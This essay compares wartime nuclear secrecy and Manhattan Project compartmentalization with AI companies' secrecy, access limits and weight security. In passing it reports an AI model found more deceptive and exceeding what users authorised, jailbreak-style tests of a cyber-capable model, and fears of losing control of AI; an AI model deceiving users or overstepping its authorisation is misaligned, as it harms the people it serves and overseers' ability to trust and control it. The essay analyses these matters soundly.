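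The physicists of 1940 were withholding something close to a method, since a reader could have learned from Fermi's value for carbon which kind of reactor to build. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) treats methods as the most urgent secret in AI. He estimated that the American labs' unpublished techniques could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, while a thief who took the weights of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, would gain little without the methods used to build it. He expected weights to matter far more once they were those of an AGI.

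A company that restricts access to a model may therefore still reveal a more important secret in its papers. Most frontier developers instead publish little about their methods and sell access to almost anyone.

### How companies came to publish less

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it, but released only a small version of the model. It feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It released larger versions in stages and the full weights in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This protective secrecy about weights lasted nine months, but OpenAI had described the method, and in August two graduates of Brown University put online a model of the same size that they had trained themselves.

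OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers in March 2023, but the technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that he expected safety to become more important later.

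Google DeepMind, which had long published its research much as a university department would, tightened its rules too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months to keep its competitive edge. Weisskopf's telegram to Paris had also proposed a delay, but it would have applied to every laboratory rather than one company's staff, and was meant to keep results from Germany rather than from other AI companies.

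The best measure of how AI companies' openness has changed is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics led by a group at Stanford score companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. In the December 2025 edition, companies were least open about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models. The academics changed some of the questions and companies between editions, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 in December 2025. It does not train the most capable models and has less of a lead to protect, so its score fits the view that companies withhold information for competitive reasons.

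Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading labs had published everything until a couple of years earlier but had since stopped publishing their advances. He wanted them to guard these advances better and cited quantitative trading firms, which bet on markets with mathematical models, as an example. People in the business had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. But traders don't think their formulas are weapons, and an AI company would hide a valuable method whether or not its leaders thought AI was a superweapon, so secrecy about methods is weak evidence that they do.

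Restrictions on access are more informative, because a company that sells access loses money by refusing it. Several companies did refuse it in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic explained that the skills that help defenders would also help attackers if everyone had access to the model. It therefore gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work.

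About 50 organisations took part, according to Dataconomy (2026). The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists Google and Microsoft among them, so Anthropic gave the model to some of its competitors while keeping it from the public. A company that wanted only to protect its lead is unlikely to have done that. Anthropic also gave up sales that its own rules allowed. It noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs, did not require the restriction.

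The restriction therefore looks mainly protective, but the danger it addressed was much smaller than that of a superweapon. In the same document, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, though it saw warning signs for the future. The restriction was meant to gain time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought it sounded necessary because the software industry as a whole needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which software makers could repair before attackers had similar tools. Secrecy about the bomb did not work this way, because nobody could make a city safe from it in a few months.

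According to mythos.one, an unofficial site about these models, Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Mythos Preview was still open only to the partners in September. By then, according to the site's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic was offering one newer model in two forms. The public form, Claude Fable 5.1, declines risky requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5.1 answers more of these requests, but only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

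Anthropic was much less forthcoming about how it made Mythos Preview. The system card runs to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, but covers the training data and process in only a few paragraphs. Anthropic says there that it used a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A competitor or a foreign army would learn very little from this. Anthropic gave no reason for the brevity, and a company would write much the same about a harmless product.

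OpenAI set different rules for a similar danger. In the same month it opened its cybersecurity programme to what it called thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Users who proved more about themselves got more powerful functions, and those in the top tier could use a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. At the end of April OpenAI announced a successor, which it also planned to distribute more broadly than Anthropic had distributed Mythos. If OpenAI's models were weaker, wider access may have been just as prudent. But nobody judged both companies' models by one standard, as Breit had done for papers from different laboratories.

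### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI faced a more acute form of the same problem that autumn. Its Preparedness Framework sorts models by the harm they could do, and the highest level is Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level.

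A Critical model is far short of Mitre's "wonder weapon", which would leave an enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace, but it is a step towards one. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days.

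OpenAI withheld Astra's most dangerous functions from ordinary users. They could ask the model to check code for security flaws but not to write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but it gave no date. It had also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

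The public and the testers use the same underlying model, so those safeguards are what keep a paying customer from using the withheld functions. OpenAI tested them with requests designed to trick a model into helping with an attack. Astra refused 91.5% of these, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Far fewer than the remaining 8.5% would succeed in practice, because they would also have to get past automatic filters and monitoring. That risk may be reasonable for a hacking tool, whose victims can repair the damage, but it would be unacceptable for a weapon that could decide a war.

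OpenAI's motive for the restriction is mixed. It has a protective reason to keep attack functions from strangers, but Fortune (2026) reported that it also saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. That gives it good reason to vet customers for the strongest version and offer it to them as a special service. Outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which motive is behind it.

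The Astra tests led OpenAI closer to the physicists' practice. The model discovered two unknown flaws in widely used software during an evaluation, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Computer security researchers have long reported flaws to the maker privately, waited for the repair and then published under their own names. Like Weisskopf's proposal, this custom delays publication without denying the discoverer credit, and rival companies follow it. But it covers flaws in software, and no AI company applies it to its training methods.

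On 28 September OpenAI went further and shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI had made it less "lazy", or less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had found it difficult to make a model persistent without also making it overstep. OpenAI withheld the model from everyone outside the company. It gave no new release date, according to *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Mediafax report citing Reuters.

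OpenAI's decision was costly and came a day before its annual developer conference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision was meant to protect people, but it has little in common with the secrecy of 1940. Szilard wanted to keep an enemy from using a result that worked, while OpenAI kept its customers from using a model that misbehaved and told the press why. A car maker that found faulty brakes would do the same, perhaps with equally sincere concern for safety, without thinking its car was a weapon.

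### Mathematics from an unreleased model

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts online, in 372 groups of related results, from a model that it would not let anyone else use. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Independent mathematicians had not yet checked many of the manuscripts. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results were available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

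OpenAI withheld the model, its name and the prompts, but held back the results for only a few weeks. OpenAI claimed in September that the model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it didn't identify them, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't check such a claim. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly but set no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

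The company had previously published results before releasing the model behind them. In February it posted a model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The October release had something like an outside reviewer, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had formed to advise it and other AI companies on presenting such results. But the panel's advice was the opposite of Breit's. It urged companies to publish promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power, and to avoid turning results into marketing, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed this advice only in part. It gave overall estimates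 of computing power but not the figure for each problem or the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that until outsiders could use the model and repeat the work, people should treat any claim that a single AI agent had solved a problem in one attempt as unverified.

One of OpenAI's results also led to a dispute about credit. Scientific American reported that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that the company's first announcement seemed to take no account of them. Breit faced a different problem, because his committee had to protect credit for authors who withheld their findings.

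OpenAI seems to have held back the prompts because of competition, or perhaps mere reluctance. The wording of a question about algebra seems unlikely to help an enemy, but it could help a rival work out how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the people directing it. OpenAI may have kept the model private to prevent harm, since a model that can do research mathematics may also be able to do more dangerous things. OpenAI's word "responsibly" suggests this reason but doesn't establish it.

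The announcement reveals more than either omission about whether OpenAI treated the model as a superweapon. A government with a secret weapon programme would not publish hundreds of results showing its progress. Soviet physicists had to infer the American bomb project from the names missing from journals, whereas anyone could read in the newspaper that OpenAI had a much stronger mathematical model. Rivals then knew that such a model was possible and roughly how much computing a result required. Someone who thought the model would give its first possessor decisive power would have had strong reason to keep its existence secret.

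Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects more concealment later. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they have it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen this gap because they would fear competitors, a public backlash and being shut down by the government. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. That gap is shorter than Kokotajlo guessed, although some of the model's abilities may have appeared earlier in training. Outsiders can measure the gap only for models that companies have announced, so they would miss any model that a company was successfully hiding.

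### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement about the danger of their own work. It is the closest thing in AI to Szilard's campaign. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which also reproduces the text.

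Szilard had trouble getting well-known physicists to lend their names. The organisers of this letter had them from the start, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also mentions signatories from Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz found only xAI conspicuously absent. He quotes a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of the first day, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

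| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares understate support among researchers, because the staff numbers include non-researchers and, as Mowshowitz notes, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. A single day is also too short to conclude that the remaining staff are opponents.

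Szilard had asked physicists to immediately stop publishing particular results. The signatories of the 2026 letter wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary, but they did not call for a pause, and none of them promised to withhold anything. They were concerned with the speed of research rather than with who might read about it. The danger they described was losing control of AI, whereas Szilard feared that Hitler would have the bomb. Leo Gao of OpenAI did compare AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, but a person can fear such a reaction without believing that it will give a weapon to whoever starts it.

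Both groups understood that restraint by one party would fail. The signatories wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, much as Wigner had warned Dirac in 1939. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. Weisskopf had tried to solve this by letting physicists keep credit for being first while they delayed publication. The letter contains no comparable offer to companies that would lose customers by waiting, though the "governance tools" might one day include one.

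AI companies also face a legal obstacle that the physicists did not. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust issues, because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies. The laboratories in Szilard's pact were not competing for customers. Antitrust law gives the signatories a good reason to turn to the government first, whereas Szilard began with his colleagues.

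A signature on the letter is weak evidence of how worried the signer was, because a mild worrier could sign as easily as someone who expected catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who admired the letter, thought its wording clever because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks or wanting a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticised the same vagueness and said that the letter played down the danger. The signatories who wanted to remain anonymous presumably thought that signing might harm them. The comments that some people added in their own words are better evidence, since the letter did not require them to say anything so strong.

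The signatories' employers held back little after the letter. Within six weeks, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), both companies had paused some training after accidents with their models, but in September they were also said to be working on new, more powerful ones. This is consistent with the letter, which asked only for preparations, and with Szilard's conduct in April 1939, when he let his paper go to print because the pact had failed. If sincere believers carry on when they can't get an agreement, carrying on is weak evidence of insincerity.

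Some politicians wanted the companies to reach an agreement themselves. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) on 3 September, the legislators behind three state laws on AI safety called on all frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Admiral Bowen had made a similar suggestion in April 1940, that the physicists get together and censor themselves, and they had a committee running within about two months. Its task was simpler, because it only had to delay papers, and anyone who read the journals could see whether a physicist had published anyway. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a company has slowed its research.

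### What open releases reveal

Some companies release model weights, and sometimes training methods, that they would hide if they thought the models were superweapons. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. In July 2026 supporters of open weights published their own letter. Anthropic did not sign it, although Willison quotes the company as saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The pacing letter appeared days after the same labs had championed openness, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. An open release is strong evidence that a company does not consider that model a superweapon, but much weaker evidence of what it expects of later models. OpenAI's open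 models were weaker than the best ones it sold, and a company that is behind may give its weights away to win users from the leaders.

Fear of AI can lead someone to favour openness about what a model can do. Kokotajlo once thought that openness in AGI development was dangerous because it would speed up a race. He changed his mind after concluding that the race was happening anyway and that the Chinese government would learn the important facts by spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also worries that a few dozen people working in secret would overlook signs that their AI was out of control. He therefore wants companies to publish what their newest systems can do, explain why they think those systems are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test them, but he would still keep the weights from terrorists.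 If AI companies came to share his fears, their safety reports would get longer. A reader who expected them to respond with secrecy, as Szilard did to fission, would wrongly take the longer reports as a sign that the companies did not see AI as a superweapon.

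## Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project and in AI companies

A laboratory that publishes nothing can still lose its secrets through its own staff. Suppose that n people know a secret, and that each has the same small probability q of passing it to an enemy, whatever the others do. The probability that it gets out is then

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, a secret that 30 people know has about a 3% chance of getting out, and a secret that 1,000 people know has about a 63% chance. Background checks lower each person's chance of leaking, and compartmentalization lowers the number of people who know. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of compartmentalization, because spies look for jobs that give them access to the secret rather than ending up in teams at random.

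### Need to know

The rule that workers should learn only what their task required predated Groves's command. In June 1940 the Uranium Committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee, a new body for military research. The new body demanded strict compartmentalization and a security clearance for every employee. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the Army's precautions in 1942 at first resembled those of most other Army engineer districts. They would have shown an observer only that the Army had a secret war project, one of many.

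After Groves took charge that September, the Army extended the rule to almost everything the project did. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and described his rule as too simple to misunderstand. Managers divided the staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody could tell from one part what the whole was for. Suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several firms. At the plant that separated uranium-235 with magnets, workers got a plausible but false account of what they were making.

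The main sites were far apart, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Los Alamos became "Site Y" in correspondence, plutonium became "94", and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, became "A. H. Comas". Censors inspected all mail entering or leaving Los Alamos, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. Badge colours showed how much a person was allowed to know. Construction workers and junior engineers usually had red or blue badges, and the leading scientists, who generally knew the aim was an atomic bomb, had white ones.

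Even the heads of laboratories could not share information freely. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, agreed on what the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could exchange. The laboratories could share only data that would help the work at both places, and nothing about production reactors, weapons or schedules. The agreement named the people who could take part. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago and talk in person.

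### Whom Groves trusted

Security officers checked employees' backgrounds and looked more closely at people whose records raised doubts, such as scientists who had recently arrived from countries under Axis control. Groves sometimes overruled the officers. Oppenheimer had given money to causes the Communists supported, and his wife and brother had once been Communists. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have". Groves considered him loyal and essential, and later wrote that in all such decisions "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

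Groves had no doubt that he was building a decisive weapon, and he knowingly accepted a security risk to get it sooner. So if an AI company skips a precaution because it would slow the work, that alone is weak evidence that its leaders don't believe AI is a superweapon. But Groves made his exception within an otherwise strict system. Counterintelligence agents accompanied Oppenheimer almost everywhere as bodyguards, and Pash had recommended that such guards also keep a check on him. An outsider therefore has to look at how a company treats its riskiest people once it has decided it needs them.

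### Keeping Congress and the newspapers quiet

Groves applied his rule to members of Congress too. At first he could pay for the project with money Congress had already given the War Department, but the estimate for the 1945 fiscal year, at least $600 million, was too large for that. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, briefed three House leaders. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. Most other members voted for the money without knowing what it would buy. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumours of waste, refused to vote for it on those terms and insisted on an inspection. He and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge in May.

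In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo attributes the secrecy towards Congress partly to fear that Congress would cut off funding. Robert Norris supports this in his biography of Groves, *Racing for the Bomb*, where he writes that one aim of the secrecy was to keep knowledge from anyone in Congress or the executive branch who might interfere. The managers of any large programme with doubtful prospects have that motive, whether or not they are building a weapon. Some of the project's secrecy is therefore poor evidence of what its leaders thought about the bomb. Similarly, if an AI company hid its plans from regulators, some of that secrecy would be poor evidence of what its leaders thought about AI.

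The project had to be more tactful with the press. Its censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, but they found revealing articles only after publication. In February 1943 Bush proposed using the voluntary code under which American newspapers and broadcasters avoided certain military subjects. Groves and the head of Army intelligence feared that this might do more harm than good, but reluctantly agreed. On 28 June the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium and related subjects. It added several elements unrelated to the bomb so that the list would not reveal too much by itself.

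Groves also wanted to suppress harmless articles that might draw attention to the project, according to passages from his memoir in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025). He worried most about publications that an enemy agent or a well-informed scientist was likely to read. The request worked fairly well, but it had no legal force. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a forbidden city in New Mexico and named Oppenheimer as its head. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) is the standard history of American nuclear secrecy, considers this the worst of the project's press leaks. He writes that Groves wanted to have the reporter drafted but gave up the idea because the man was about seventy.

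Nothing comparable exists for AI. Reporters describe unreleased models and unannounced research directions every week, often based on conversations with employees. If the US government has asked editors not to cover the subject, they have ignored the request.

### The exception at Los Alamos

Scientists resented the rules because they were used to telling each other everything. Oppenheimer insisted that his laboratory could not solve its problems without weekly meetings of the whole senior staff, and Groves let it hold them. Anyone at Los Alamos with a white badge could attend and hear about work in other divisions. In exchange, the laboratory was kept isolated, so this knowledge stayed on the site.

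Events in the summer of 1944 showed why Oppenheimer wanted scientists to know about work outside their own groups. Emilio Segrè's group had measured plutonium from the first large reactor and found that it gave off too many stray neutrons for the simplest bomb design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could split. Within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which needed physicists, chemists and explosives experts to work on one device. If each group had known only its own task, they would probably have taken longer to see that the plan had failed and to find a replacement.

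The physicist Edward Condon found even Los Alamos too restrictive. He left after about a month and wrote that the compartmentalization policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who worked at the Chicago laboratory, told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that without it "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". By that estimate, the bomb would have been ready in January 1944, before the Allied landings in Normandy.

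Szilard's claim has some merit. The Uranium Committee ignored the British report for months in 1941 while its chairman, Lyman Briggs, kept it in his safe, where the other members did not see it. But Briggs was slow and cautious, and a bolder chairman could have acted on the report without showing it to many people. Szilard also had a long quarrel with Groves and was campaigning against military control of atomic energy when he testified. His figure of eighteen months is a guess that nobody can check.

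Groves replied in his memoir that compartmentalization had made people more efficient because it made them "stick to their knitting". Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, saw how one group worked before and after learning the purpose of its work. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, he described soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose, and they completed nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Some of the gain came from running several problems at once, but by Feynman's account the soldiers themselves invented many of the improvements after they learned what they were doing.

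Feynman also described how secrecy could have killed workers at Oak Ridge. They were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, and the Army did not want to tell them because that would reveal what the uranium was for. He went there and explained it anyway, with Oppenheimer's backing.

James Franck, a physicist who had also disliked the rules, gave perhaps the fairest judgement of them in September 1945. He conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but thought it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. A company that split up its research as the Army did would suffer similar losses. Few firms would accept them merely to protect a product, so a company's willingness to do so suggests that it sees its research as more than that.

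### Leaks and spies

Groves commissioned a secret official history of the project in late 1944, and the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* page now offers all 36 volumes, though some passages are still classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, the security volume records that agents handled over 1,500 leaks of secret information, over 1,000 investigations of suspected subversives, about 200 of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage.

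Those 1,500 cases come to about one for every 80 workers at the project's peak. Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people passed through the project, because so many quit and had to be replaced, which makes the rate closer to one in 300. Most of the cases involved careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that one agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years to watch suspects.

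Investigators caught Soviet informants at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories during the war. The laboratories dismissed them, and the Army drafted some and sent them to posts where they could learn nothing secret. Investigators found no German or Japanese spies. This may show that the secrecy rules worked, or only that neither country tried very hard.

The most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, and the project's agents did not discover them until after Japan had surrendered. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came with the British team and worked on implosion. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his deliveries of Los Alamos secrets from June 1945, but he had been passing information to Soviet intelligence since 1941, when he worked on the bomb in Britain. In the autumn of 1944, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, offered the Soviets what he knew about implosion.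 American codebreakers identified him from Soviet telegrams after the war, but the government never charged him because a trial would have revealed that it could read the telegrams. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

Fuchs and Hall both knew much more than a single task required because Groves had relaxed his need-to-know rule at Los Alamos. The scientists there had to talk to each other to finish the bomb, and those conversations gave a spy most of what he wanted. George Koval, a Soviet agent whom the Army had drafted and sent to Oak Ridge, also had broad access because his job in radiation safety took him through many of the plants. Someone has to check the whole of a secret installation, and the need-to-know rule can't restrict that person very closely.

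These failures happened under people who certainly believed in the weapon, so the presence of a spy at an AI company is weak evidence about what its leaders believe. The precautions the company took against spying, and how much inconvenience it accepted for them, are better evidence.

### RAND's five levels

If AI companies guarded their models as the Army guarded the bomb, they would vet their staff, divide their training methods among teams and defend the model weights against foreign governments. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness also calls for researchers to work in rooms built for classified information, several people to approve every program before it runs, and the National Security Agency to keep attacking the system to find vulnerabilities. He thought that only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough, though thousands had access at the time. Limiting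 access to those dozens would cut n in the formula by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

For weights there is a more precise yardstick. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report of 2024, Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to intercepting chips on their way to the data centre. They then defined five security levels by the attack that a company at each level could probably defeat:

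| Level | Attack that the company can probably defeat | Rough resources of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
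| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company should start with ordinary good practice by keeping all copies of the weights on a few well-controlled systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them and hiring outsiders to try to break in. Level 5 requires, among other things, that the weights stay on computers with almost no connection to the outside world. Nevo and colleagues judged Level 5 impossible at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion from talking to a security expert, who estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect an AGI's weights, China could probably steal them if that were its top priority.

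A superweapon would be the top priority of every rival's intelligence service, so level 5 corresponds to Los Alamos. Level 3 would suit a valuable trade secret, since criminals and disloyal employees threaten any rich company. Companies that go beyond level 3 are the interesting cases, because they would be spending money to defend against an enemy that mainly cares about military power. Even this is uncertain, since governments also steal designs for commercial use.

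### Where the companies stand

In 2024 Google DeepMind rated its security at level 0 on its own scale from 0 to 4, where only level 4 gave a chance against the most determined states. Situational Awareness notes this rating, though Aschenbrenner thought the company was perhaps the best defended of the labs. A year later the company adopted RAND's security levels. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 4, which is below RAND's highest level, for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. Yet such a model would matter most to anybody who expects superintelligence. The company also warned that strong security at one company would achieve little unless the others adopted it as well.

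Anthropic described its defences in more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had over 100 security controls in place, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to approve any access to the weights. Its standard did not promise protection against the most sophisticated insiders or a state's targeted operations. That puts it near RAND's level 3, though it falls short of the protection against insiders that RAND includes at that level.

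One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because weights are very large. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the file ÷ speed at which data can leave

A two-terabyte file would take a little over two days to steal at ten megabytes a second, and about 230 days at a hundredth of that speed. The slower theft would give the company many chances to notice it. Groves had a similar advantage with plutonium, because a thief would have had to physically remove it.

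The limit does not protect training methods. An employee who understands a method can explain it in conversation, which no network filter will detect. Only compartmentalization protects methods from someone who has passed the background check, and it burdens researchers more than any other precaution.

Some AI companies have introduced compartmentalization. OpenAI had put projects into what employees called "tents", according to a Financial Times report of July 2025. While the company was developing its reasoning model o1 under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the Strawberry tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office. The company also kept some of its technology on isolated computers, used fingerprint scans at certain doors and blocked unapproved internet connections. Most of these measures resemble those Groves used in the Manhattan Project,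 but they also resemble practice at Apple, where engineers have long had to check that a colleague has clearance for an unreleased phone before talking about it. The tents are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI sees its models as weapons.

The Financial Times's account of OpenAI's motives also fits competitive secrecy. OpenAI sped up the changes after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building by copying answers from OpenAI's models. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expected companies to build more internal silos as they approached AGI, until only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff knew what the newest system could do. The change from 2024 to 2025 was in that direction but stopped well short of the secrecy he predicted.

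Enforcement may have become stricter since. *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, an article on the minor news site The AZB, mentions that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 over alleged violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed the circumstances and worried that employees would find it harder to discuss safety. If they are right, OpenAI's rules may do harm like that at Oak Ridge, where secrecy left workers without a warning.

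Private companies are weakest at vetting. They can call former employers and look for a criminal record, but they cannot run the investigation behind a government clearance or threaten a leaker with prison, as Aschenbrenner points out. Excluding foreigners would be the easiest substitute, but during the war it would have kept out Fermi, who was a citizen of an enemy country for most of 1942, and Szilard, who had come from Hungary. It would not have kept out Hall or David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who spied at Los Alamos, because both were born in New York.

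Outsiders can't be certain how secure AI companies are, because a company with strong security has good reason not to reveal how it works. No frontier developer has publicly shown that it could stop a state determined to steal its weights.

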